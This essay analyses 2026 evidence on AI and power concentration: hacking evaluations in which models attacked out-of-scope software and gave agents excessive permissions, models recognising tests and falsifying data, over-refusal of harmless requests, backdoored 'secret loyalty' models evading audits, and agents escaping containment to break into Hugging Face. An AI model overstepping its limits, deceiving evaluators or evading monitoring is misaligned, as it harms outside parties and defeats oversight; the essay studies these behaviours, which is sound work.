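According to the instrumental convergence thesis, capable planners will gather access and resources for almost any goal. Hacking tests are a convenient way to look for this behaviour, because the tester asks the model to break into something but limits how it may do so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets a scope and rules for each of its hacking tasks, and in July 2026 it reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

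In September 2026 the institute published a test of how far a model would go. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking tasks before the model's public release. In the simulation, earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2 per cent of Astra's runs included a completed attack on outside software that other people rely on, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

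OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, gives a lower figure for the institute's evaluation, 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. The reason for the difference is unclear. The card also reports that the figure fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4 per cent, when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. This thirtyfold drop suggests that Astra mostly assumed it could do whatever wasn't explicitly forbidden. But misunderstanding can't explain every case, because Astra often asked for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply, even when its written reasoning identified the reply as automated.

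OpenAI ran its own tests of whether models respect limits, without the additional safeguards used in its products. Astra did much better than Sol in these tests. The table shows the results alongside the institute's.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after meeting a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
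| Attacked a planted target outside its task when the task was nearly impossible | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Completed an attack outside its scope (the institute's test) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A difference in skill may explain part of the reversal in the last row, which counts completed attacks, because Sol may have failed at some that it started. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Sol never broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. Skill probably doesn't explain all of the reversal, because the institute found that Astra also engaged more often in a range of unsanctioned attack activities.

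The tests also involved different situations. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and that training may have generalised better to its own tests than to one based on real cases of models attacking outside software. Astra's excellent record on one kind of limit therefore poorly predicted how it would treat another.

OpenAI also took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, had Sol and Astra continue them in a simulation, and used another model to flag misconduct. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct (0.063 per cent) and Sol received 73. At Astra's rate, ten million tasks would produce about 6,300 serious flags, although tasks outside OpenAI may differ. In one flagged case, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour to fix failing code. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the user's chat, source-code and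 task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions.

Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. In nearly all of these tests, the models overreached to finish a job somebody had given them. None of the tests gave a model months to accumulate money, compute or access for later use, which would be much closer to the behaviour that the power-seeking theorems concern. The results are good evidence that current models sometimes ignore other people's boundaries, but only weak evidence about whether they would try to gain power in general.

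### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Astra for the system card. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

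If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can understate or overstate how often it would break the rules in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 2 per cent of test runs and recognises half of the runs as tests. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, all the violations come from the other half, and its rate in ordinary use would be 4 per cent. If it breaks the rules only when it correctly concludes that nothing real is at stake, its rate in ordinary use would be zero.

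The second possibility is the main reason to doubt the institute's result. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. A model can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are simulated. OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then acted outside their scope on real systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's own tests, so this behaviour also occurs outside simulations.

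Researchers mostly read a model's written reasoning to tell whether it recognises a test, but this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The 41 and 50 per cent figures are therefore best read as minimums. When OpenAI left out coding tasks where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. That result is reassuring only if the models usually write down their suspicions that they are being tested.

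More realistic tests would help, but they could not settle how a far more capable system would behave, because a model may behave well only because it has almost no chance of seizing power. Misbehaviour in a test is more informative, since it at least shows that training has not removed the tendency to misbehave.

### Help with power grabs

If AI models reliably refused to help anyone take power illegitimately, a would-be usurper would not have enough help. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse requests that would shift power. They knew of no earlier evaluation that had done so. They gave 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese developers, 576 such requests and 192 control requests. The controls would not shift power, but a cautious model might still decline them, as it might a request for dark fiction.

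Models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5 per cent of requests to take power away from someone without gaining any, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take someone else's power for oneself. The order was the same for all 24 models. They refused 20.3 per cent of the control requests, such as requests for dark fiction, which is only slightly less often than they refused requests to take someone else's power.

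Models refused more often when more people stood to lose power. They refused to help with 13.8 per cent of power grabs against an individual but 41.3 per cent of those against a society. The control requests showed no such trend, so the models seem to respond to the scale of a power grab and not just to a suspicious tone. They still gave some useful help with almost three fifths of the power grabs against a society.

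That does not mean they failed three fifths of the time, because the requests specify no method and exclude illegal means, and many legitimate activities take power from somebody. An opposition candidate, for example, is trying to take power from the government, and a model that refused to help with her speech would favor the incumbent.

Developers' written rules depend on the information that these requests leave out. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Its criteria for legitimacy are whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the actor is open about what it is doing. Its reasoning closely resembles Forethought's argument about coups, that an AI model should refuse as a soldier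 or official might. OpenAI's Model Spec is less detailed on this point, but rules out using the company's models to erode participation in civic processes.

*PowerBench* cannot show whether models obey either document, because a model can't judge whether a plan is legitimate without knowing the method. The results at least point in the direction the rules favour. A more demanding test would ask for help with a clearly illegitimate act, such as cancelling an election without legal authority. Martorell and colleagues leave unethical requests to future work. The test would also split the plan into many innocent-looking tasks, since someone organising a coup would have little reason to describe all of it to a model.

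Other features of the experiment probably make refusal look more reliable than it is. The models answered each request only once, so a persistent user might have obtained more help. They also answered without extended reasoning, which lowered the refusal rate on average in a preliminary check on eight models. An automated judge identified refusals, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88 per cent of a sample of 60.

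Refusal rates also varied widely around the average, with one model refusing 1 per cent of the power-shifting requests and another refusing 35 per cent. Someone trying to seize power can choose the most compliant model that is good enough for the job, so strict rules at one company give limited protection if a rival with a capable model has none.

Martorell and colleagues also rewrote the requests to come from an AI agent, and the odds of refusal roughly doubled. At that ratio, a refusal rate of 24 per cent would rise to about 40 per cent. This might slow an AI takeover that relied on help from other models, but the protection is weak if an agent can claim to be human.

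Nationality had a smaller effect. Models were slightly more willing to help users from other countries take power from Americans than the reverse. This bias did not depend on whether the developer was American or Chinese, so there is no sign in this experiment that companies have trained their models to favour their own country in such requests.

All these figures describe what an ordinary user can get from a released model. The argument about human takeover mostly concerns people who control a model and could retrain it or give it different rules. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Public tests may therefore reveal least about the models most useful for a coup, such as those for military work or internal research.

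### Audits for hidden loyalties

A controller might also give a model a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term only for loyalties that somebody intended. The loyalty can be narrow, so that a fixed phrase triggers a fixed action, or broad, so that the model judges when and how to serve its beneficiary. Researchers have so far built and tested the narrower kinds.

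Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, to favour one politician. The models encouraged users who seemed to hold extreme views to act on them when this would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of suitable test conversations, but in at most 1 per cent of similar ones about a different politician.

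The audits were "black-box", meaning the auditors could give the model text and read its output but could not examine its internal workings. They questioned the model directly, wrote the beginning of its answers for it, and tried three other techniques. The result depended almost entirely on what the auditors already knew.

| What the auditors knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| The model might have a hidden objective | None |
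| It might have a secret loyalty | None |
| The circumstances that triggered the loyalty | None |
| The politician's name, but not the circumstances | At most 17%, depending on the technique and model |

The first three rows cover 3,150 attempts on seven versions of the model, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Petri, an automated auditing program, did no better without the name. When Petri had both the name and the circumstances, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before any loyalty training, so even a positive result means little without a comparison.

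An auditor could make that comparison by testing many politicians in many circumstances to see whether one name stood out. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries in 50 sets of circumstances, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive and suggest starting with the most likely suspects. A government worried about its own military systems could perhaps afford a larger search than a research group could, but it would still have to guess the right circumstances.

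Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate how suspicious each conversation was in random samples of 100 training conversations. When an eighth of the data was included to instil the loyalty, the monitor gave its highest rating to 7 conversations, and 5 of them were included for that purpose. When the proportion was one in 32, it gave that rating to 3 conversations, and 1 was. I estimate from the proportions that the samples contained about 12 and 3 such conversations, so the highest rating missed more than half of them.

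 A single hit could still be enough to start an investigation.

The weakness of this defence is that the developer holds the training data, and the developer's own executives may have introduced the loyalty. Other research suggests that an attacker could also disguise the data to look harmless.

In an earlier audit in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover this hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only converse with it failed. Lamerton and Roger think examining a model's internal workings may succeed where their own audits did not. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but both experiments support giving auditors deep access.

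Neither experiment involved the kind of loyalty a model would need to run a coup. A contributor to the discussion of *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that subtly favouring someone is very different from reasoning strategically on that person's behalf. A model with a strategic loyalty would have to act on it in many situations, which would give auditors more chances to notice it. But the model might also recognise an audit and behave well until it was over. The existing results don't show which effect would be stronger.

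Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a leading, publicly available model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description matches xAI's Grok 4, which users saw searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said the model had inferred that it should match the company's views. If so, the case falls outside Forethought's definition, because nobody intended it. Users noticed the behaviour quickly because they could see the searches, but a deliberately hidden loyalty would leave no such trace. Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build test models with a wider range of loyalties and measure how well existing defences work against them.

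### Persuasion and political control

A superintelligence, or a person who controlled one, might gain power by persuading people instead of overpowering them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the institute and the University of Oxford, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations make this stronger evidence than a survey, because participants gave up real money.

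An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, published in *Science* in December 2025, examined what makes AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

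Control over a model's training could help concentrate power, because whoever has it can make the model considerably more persuasive without telling its users. But if training affects persuasiveness this much, a rival with a somewhat weaker model could do the same, and the two sides' efforts might largely cancel out.

There is also a large gap between persuading someone in a conversation and controlling a country. Participants in an experiment have agreed to talk and usually pay attention, whereas voters can leave the conversation. Suppose an AI system changes the vote of 10 per cent of the people who discuss an election with it. If 5 per cent of voters have such a conversation, the system changes 0.5 per cent of the vote, and less if the other side uses AI too. If 80 per cent of voters rely on an assistant that one actor secretly controls, and no rival reaches them, an equally persuasive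 system changes 8 per cent, enough to decide many elections. The danger therefore depends at least as much on who controls the assistants people use, which these experiments did not vary, as on how persuasive each assistant is.

Someone plotting a coup might find the support of a few officers more useful than that of millions of voters. Experiments in which AI persuades strangers to change their opinions or make a donation, at little risk to themselves, provide little evidence about whether it could persuade a general to commit treason. It would be hard to design an ethical experiment that tested this.

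## Cases from 2026 that tested existing checks

Several disputes and accidents in 2026 tested real courts, contracts, company safeguards and promises, whereas laboratory tests put AI models in invented situations. Four have enough of a public record to examine in detail.

Four cases can't show how often checks on power fail, and these are far from a random sample. People know about them because somebody sued, a victim came forward or a company published a report. If AI agents broke into 20 outside systems in a year and the owners noticed only 5 of the intrusions, the public record would contain 5 intrusions, all detected, and detection would look far better than it was. The record also leaves out dangers that somebody quietly prevented. Every AI system involved in the four cases fell well short of superintelligence. A check that failed against these systems would probably do worse against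 stronger ones, and a check that held may have held only because the systems were weak.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the company began negotiating with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

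Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department replied that military decisions belong to the government. It also feared that a supplier might disable or alter a model during an operation. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argued that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war, and that no vendor should hold "a private veto over lawful operations".

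Anyone worried about concentrated power should take that argument seriously, because a company that could decide which operations its government may carry out would hold a lot of power itself. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law does not yet address what the technology can do, and a leader with enough support in the legislature can change the law.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The department then issued two formal supply chain risk designations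 under different laws. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed to counter attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
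| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the ban across agencies and the contractor boycott | Upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |

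The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference, but the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, most of which it no longer defended. The memorandum's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close". The government's threat to commandeer the product also makes little sense if it believed the product was sabotaged.

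The majority in Washington held that motive was irrelevant under the 2018 law because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, but it shapes each new version through training, and the majority reasoned that the department can't use the old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

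The courts therefore protected Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its right to criticise the government, but not its place in military systems. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes that even the California ruling left the government free to choose another supplier.

The courts also moved more slowly than the department. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court, citing an active military conflict, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. The department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude ran out in early September, about three weeks before the court ruled. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that by then 90 per cent of the department's classified AI workload had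 left Anthropic. A later victory in court would not by itself bring that work back.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. As of 20 November, the court had not decided.

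Anthropic's refusal did little to check the military. Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Forethought recommends having several suppliers as a safeguard against coups, but this also lets a government replace any supplier that refuses. Refusal works only if most capable suppliers insist on the same limits, or the law imposes those limits on all of them.

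OpenAI says it insists on similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the company's July 2026 principles, its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in the original deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If OpenAI's limits bind as the company describes, the department accepted much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. If they allow any lawful use, the main effect of Anthropic's refusal was to change the department's supplier.

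Anthropic's limits were weaker than the dispute over them suggests, because they existed only in a contract. The company could not see how the department used Claude or stop a forbidden use. A model trained to refuse such uses would be a stronger check, but the department would have even more reason to object to it.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but it still listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November, and its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael repeated on CNBC the next day that the company was a supply chain risk. A small company that depended on military contracts might have given in after the first threat. The courts also helped Anthropic withstand the pressure, since Judge Lin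 had suspended the widest measures in March.

### Restricted access to the strongest hacking models

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were asking for Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so the company limited access through Project Glasswing to organisations that would use it to defend against cyberattacks. About a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, received access first, along with some 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

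Anthropic also briefed senior officials and gave government partners access. The California court's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using Mythos in April, although the president had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely in agreement about the company. Having such a rare capability gave Anthropic some bargaining power, even with a government that was trying to punish it.

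OpenAI made a similar choice in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classified as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its own safety framework. It offered the public a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave the full capabilities to a small group of testers, which it plans to widen through a programme called Daybreak. Later that month, Google also restricted initial access to its model Gemini 4 Argon.

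Such a model helps whoever uses it first. Suppose an organisation needs three months to find and repair its worst flaws, and attackers get an equally good model four months after the first defenders do. A bank with early access finishes its repairs a month before the attackers can start. A hospital that gets the model on the same day as the attackers is exposed for three months. Restricted release protects the chosen organisations and everyone who uses their software, but others are protected only if someone else repairs their flaws or attackers happen not to target them.

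Releasing the model to everyone at once would also favor the bank over the hospital. Both would get it on the same day as the attackers, and the bank would probably have more engineers. A better way to reduce the inequality is to give more defenders early access, especially those who maintain free software that hospitals and small firms also use.

The choice of recipients is more troubling than the restriction. Anthropic and OpenAI each judged how dangerous their own model was, decided who could be trusted with it and set the terms. An executive order of 2 June provides for the NSA to test advanced models, but participation is voluntary. No legislature, court or independent body had to approve the list of recipients, and a rejected applicant could appeal only to the company. The early recipients included some of the world's largest technology companies, among them Amazon and Google, which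 also supply Anthropic's computing power.

The restrictions seem to have kept the full capabilities from the general public, but they did not limit the developers, whose staff still have access to the models. Exclusive access is one of the main risk factors for an AI-enabled coup, but in this case dozens of organisations with different interests had access, and at least two companies had comparable models. A developer that kept its best model to itself would be far more dangerous, and it could use the same safety argument to justify doing so.

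### The Hugging Face intrusion

Restricting customers' access does not help if the developer cannot control the model. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. This was a failure of containment, the technical barriers meant to isolate a system from the outside world during testing.

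METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August. The test's roughly 1,200 agents were meant to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

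That aim is modest, and it fits the laboratory evidence that current models overreach mostly to finish a job. The scale of the cooperation is more surprising. When agents can share plans and encourage each other, hundreds out of 1,200 can break the rules, and tests of single agents won't predict this. If each agent independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving, a developer would expect about one offender in a group that size and might design its safeguards accordingly.

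According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July, so the victim noticed before the developer did, even though the developer owned the agents and the computers they ran on. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and a school or a small charity might never have noticed.

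At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. One of the models had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter that controls which internet addresses a machine can look up, and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

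The July intrusion was arguably an accident in a test that deliberately encouraged hacking, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were trying to gain lasting power. But OpenAI did not know for days what hundreds of its own agents had done, even though the agents had no apparent plan to stay hidden for long. A more capable system that wanted to avoid detection would presumably be harder to detect.

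The case is also relevant to the risk of human takeover. Agents that attack an unrelated company without being told to would be poor tools for a coup, but monitoring that misses hundreds of agents working on an unauthorised project might also miss such a project when an executive had ordered it. Better monitoring would help only if the people doing it did not answer to that executive.

Outside scrutiny worked better than containment. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate and publish their findings, and a US senator opened an inquiry. The Federal Trade Commission was already examining the industry. All this took place after the harm, which is good enough for a break-in that the victim can repair, but would not be if the first serious failure were irreversible.

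### Promises to slow down

Developers can also limit their own power by stopping work when it becomes too dangerous. Anthropic once pledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this unilateral pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

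The change follows from the incentives of a race. Suppose two developers each value slowing down together at 3, racing each other at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed is worth 2, a developer does better to slow down whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspectors who can confirm what the rival is doing might then be enough to get both to slow down. If racing ahead is worth 4, racing is better whatever the rival does. Trust and inspection cannot change that, but a penalty of more than 1 for racing would.

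In July, employees of AI companies also published a letter urging restraint. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators based inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In terms of the example, the evaluators would help each company learn whether its rivals had slowed, but nobody had agreed to a penalty for failing to slow.

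OpenAI took action as well as making promises. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it put a two-week pause on the training it uses to prepare its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After the chatbot incident in September, it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

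These pauses are evidence that a leading company will accept a setback for the sake of safety, even while it is raising money and rivals are releasing new models. Their weakness as a check is that OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it was safe to resume. The pauses also followed embarrassing public incidents, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if it alone knew about a problem. The UK AI Security Institute has tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI did not abandon the series.

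On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An external auditor could see problems that a company's executives might prefer to hide, but much would depend on whom the auditor reported to and whether the company could replace an auditor who found something. Trump, who oversees the accord, was also in a court dispute with one of the signatories, so a company might hesitate to rely on him to be neutral.

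### What binding law adds

The main difference between the accord and a statute is what happens when a company stops cooperating.

| Measure | Main duties | Consequence of breaking them |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Bad publicity |
| EU AI Act, for developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of a model from the market |
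| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment, from January 2026 | Employers must not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring | Complaints and lawsuits under the state's civil rights law |

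New York's highest fine is less than an hour of OpenAI's revenue, which press reports in August put at more than $40 billion a year, or about $4.6 million an hour. The law therefore works mainly by making companies disclose their plans and accidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of three per cent of revenue. For OpenAI that would be about $1.2 billion, which even a very large company would notice, but whether the Commission will fine a leading American developer depends on politics as well as law.

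The EU can restrict or withdraw a model under its AI Act, which is the closest thing in these laws to an enforceable pause. But this power covers only the European market, and the act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A company that kept its best system for its own use, or for one government's, would avoid most of the act's requirements. Legislators can also postpone binding rules, as the EU did when it delayed its separate requirements for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

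The Illinois law applies to employers, not developers, and was not written with superintelligence in mind. Such laws could still slightly slow the gradual loss of human influence, because people who know that AI helped reject them for a job can more easily challenge the decision. Existing law may also reach developers. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair. A court that can demand internal documents may learn things that a voluntary auditor would not, though probably long after the models have been replaced.

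Binding law is weakest on military use. As Constantin notes, the EU's act excludes defence entirely, and neither New York's law nor the Illinois employment law governs what a US secretary of defence may ask an AI system to do. OpenAI says it supports American legislation on the highest-risk military uses. For now, the limits on those uses come from general laws on war and surveillance, the department's own policies, which a secretary can rewrite, and contracts with suppliers the department can replace.

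## Expert surveys, forecasts and scenarios

None of the AI systems in the disputes and accidents of 2026 was close to superintelligence, so judging how well the same checks would work on a superintelligence requires some forecasting. Researchers have asked many specialists what they expect, but hardly any of the questions were about extreme concentration of power itself. Most were about related matters, such as how many organisations will be able to build the best AI.

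### Who will be able to build the best AI

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed about 350 foreign-policy experts for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026). Asked about 2035, 46 per cent expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors, and 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Only 10 per cent chose a score between 40 and 60 on the survey's scale from 0 to 100.

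Brandt and Segal think the split among experts probably reflects two incompatible views of the technology (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). One group expects AI to improve mainly through larger models, more data and more computing power, which would keep frontier models too expensive for most. The other expects new algorithms or chips to make frontier models smaller and cheaper.

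The full results mention that respondents may also have understood "diffusion" differently, which the wording makes plausible. The questionnaire, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order*, used a scale with two or three actors at one end and dozens at the other. Someone who expected eight developers, roughly a continuation of the present industry, had no obvious place to put the marker. The percentages also seem to come from dividing the answers at the midpoint, so some of the 46 per cent may have expected more than three actors.

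Neither answer is a forecast about extreme concentration, because a field of only three developers might restrain one another, while in a field of dozens, one might own most of the chips.

Three quarters of the respondents expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states. The questionnaire defined leverage as economic, political or military power, and its nonstate actors included companies, charities, armed groups and criminal networks. Almost 70 per cent chose AI labs and large technology firms as the likeliest to gain the most. Brandt and Segal report this as an expectation that labs will be the most powerful nonstate actors, but the group that gains the most leverage may still have less than another group. A company could also gain a great deal of leverage and remain subject to the courts.

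The respondents agreed more about institutions. Over 80 per cent expected international rules on AI to be fragmented, and only 5 per cent expected regulators and courts within countries to keep pace. These forecasts are evidence against the hope that institutions will adapt by default, although over 70 per cent thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent.

The survey also asked what would change the distribution of frontier AI. More than 60 per cent of respondents said nationalising a leading lab would concentrate frontier AI, and more than 65 per cent said a major open release would spread it. A binding international treaty would also concentrate it, according to 43 per cent. The Council suggests these respondents had nuclear arms control in mind, which limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. A similar treaty on AI could slow a dangerous race but give the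 few developers it permitted more power over everyone else.

### A panel that could change its mind

In a Delphi study, organisers put the same questions to a panel of experts several times. After each round, the experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. The anonymity is meant to stop them from deferring to a famous colleague.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. If an expert gave 20 points to catastrophic harm, 30 to severe, 30 to substantial, 15 to minor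 and 5 to negligible, the mean severity for that risk would be 3.45.

These were the five most severe of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no additional measures:

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophic harm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive racing | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
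| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

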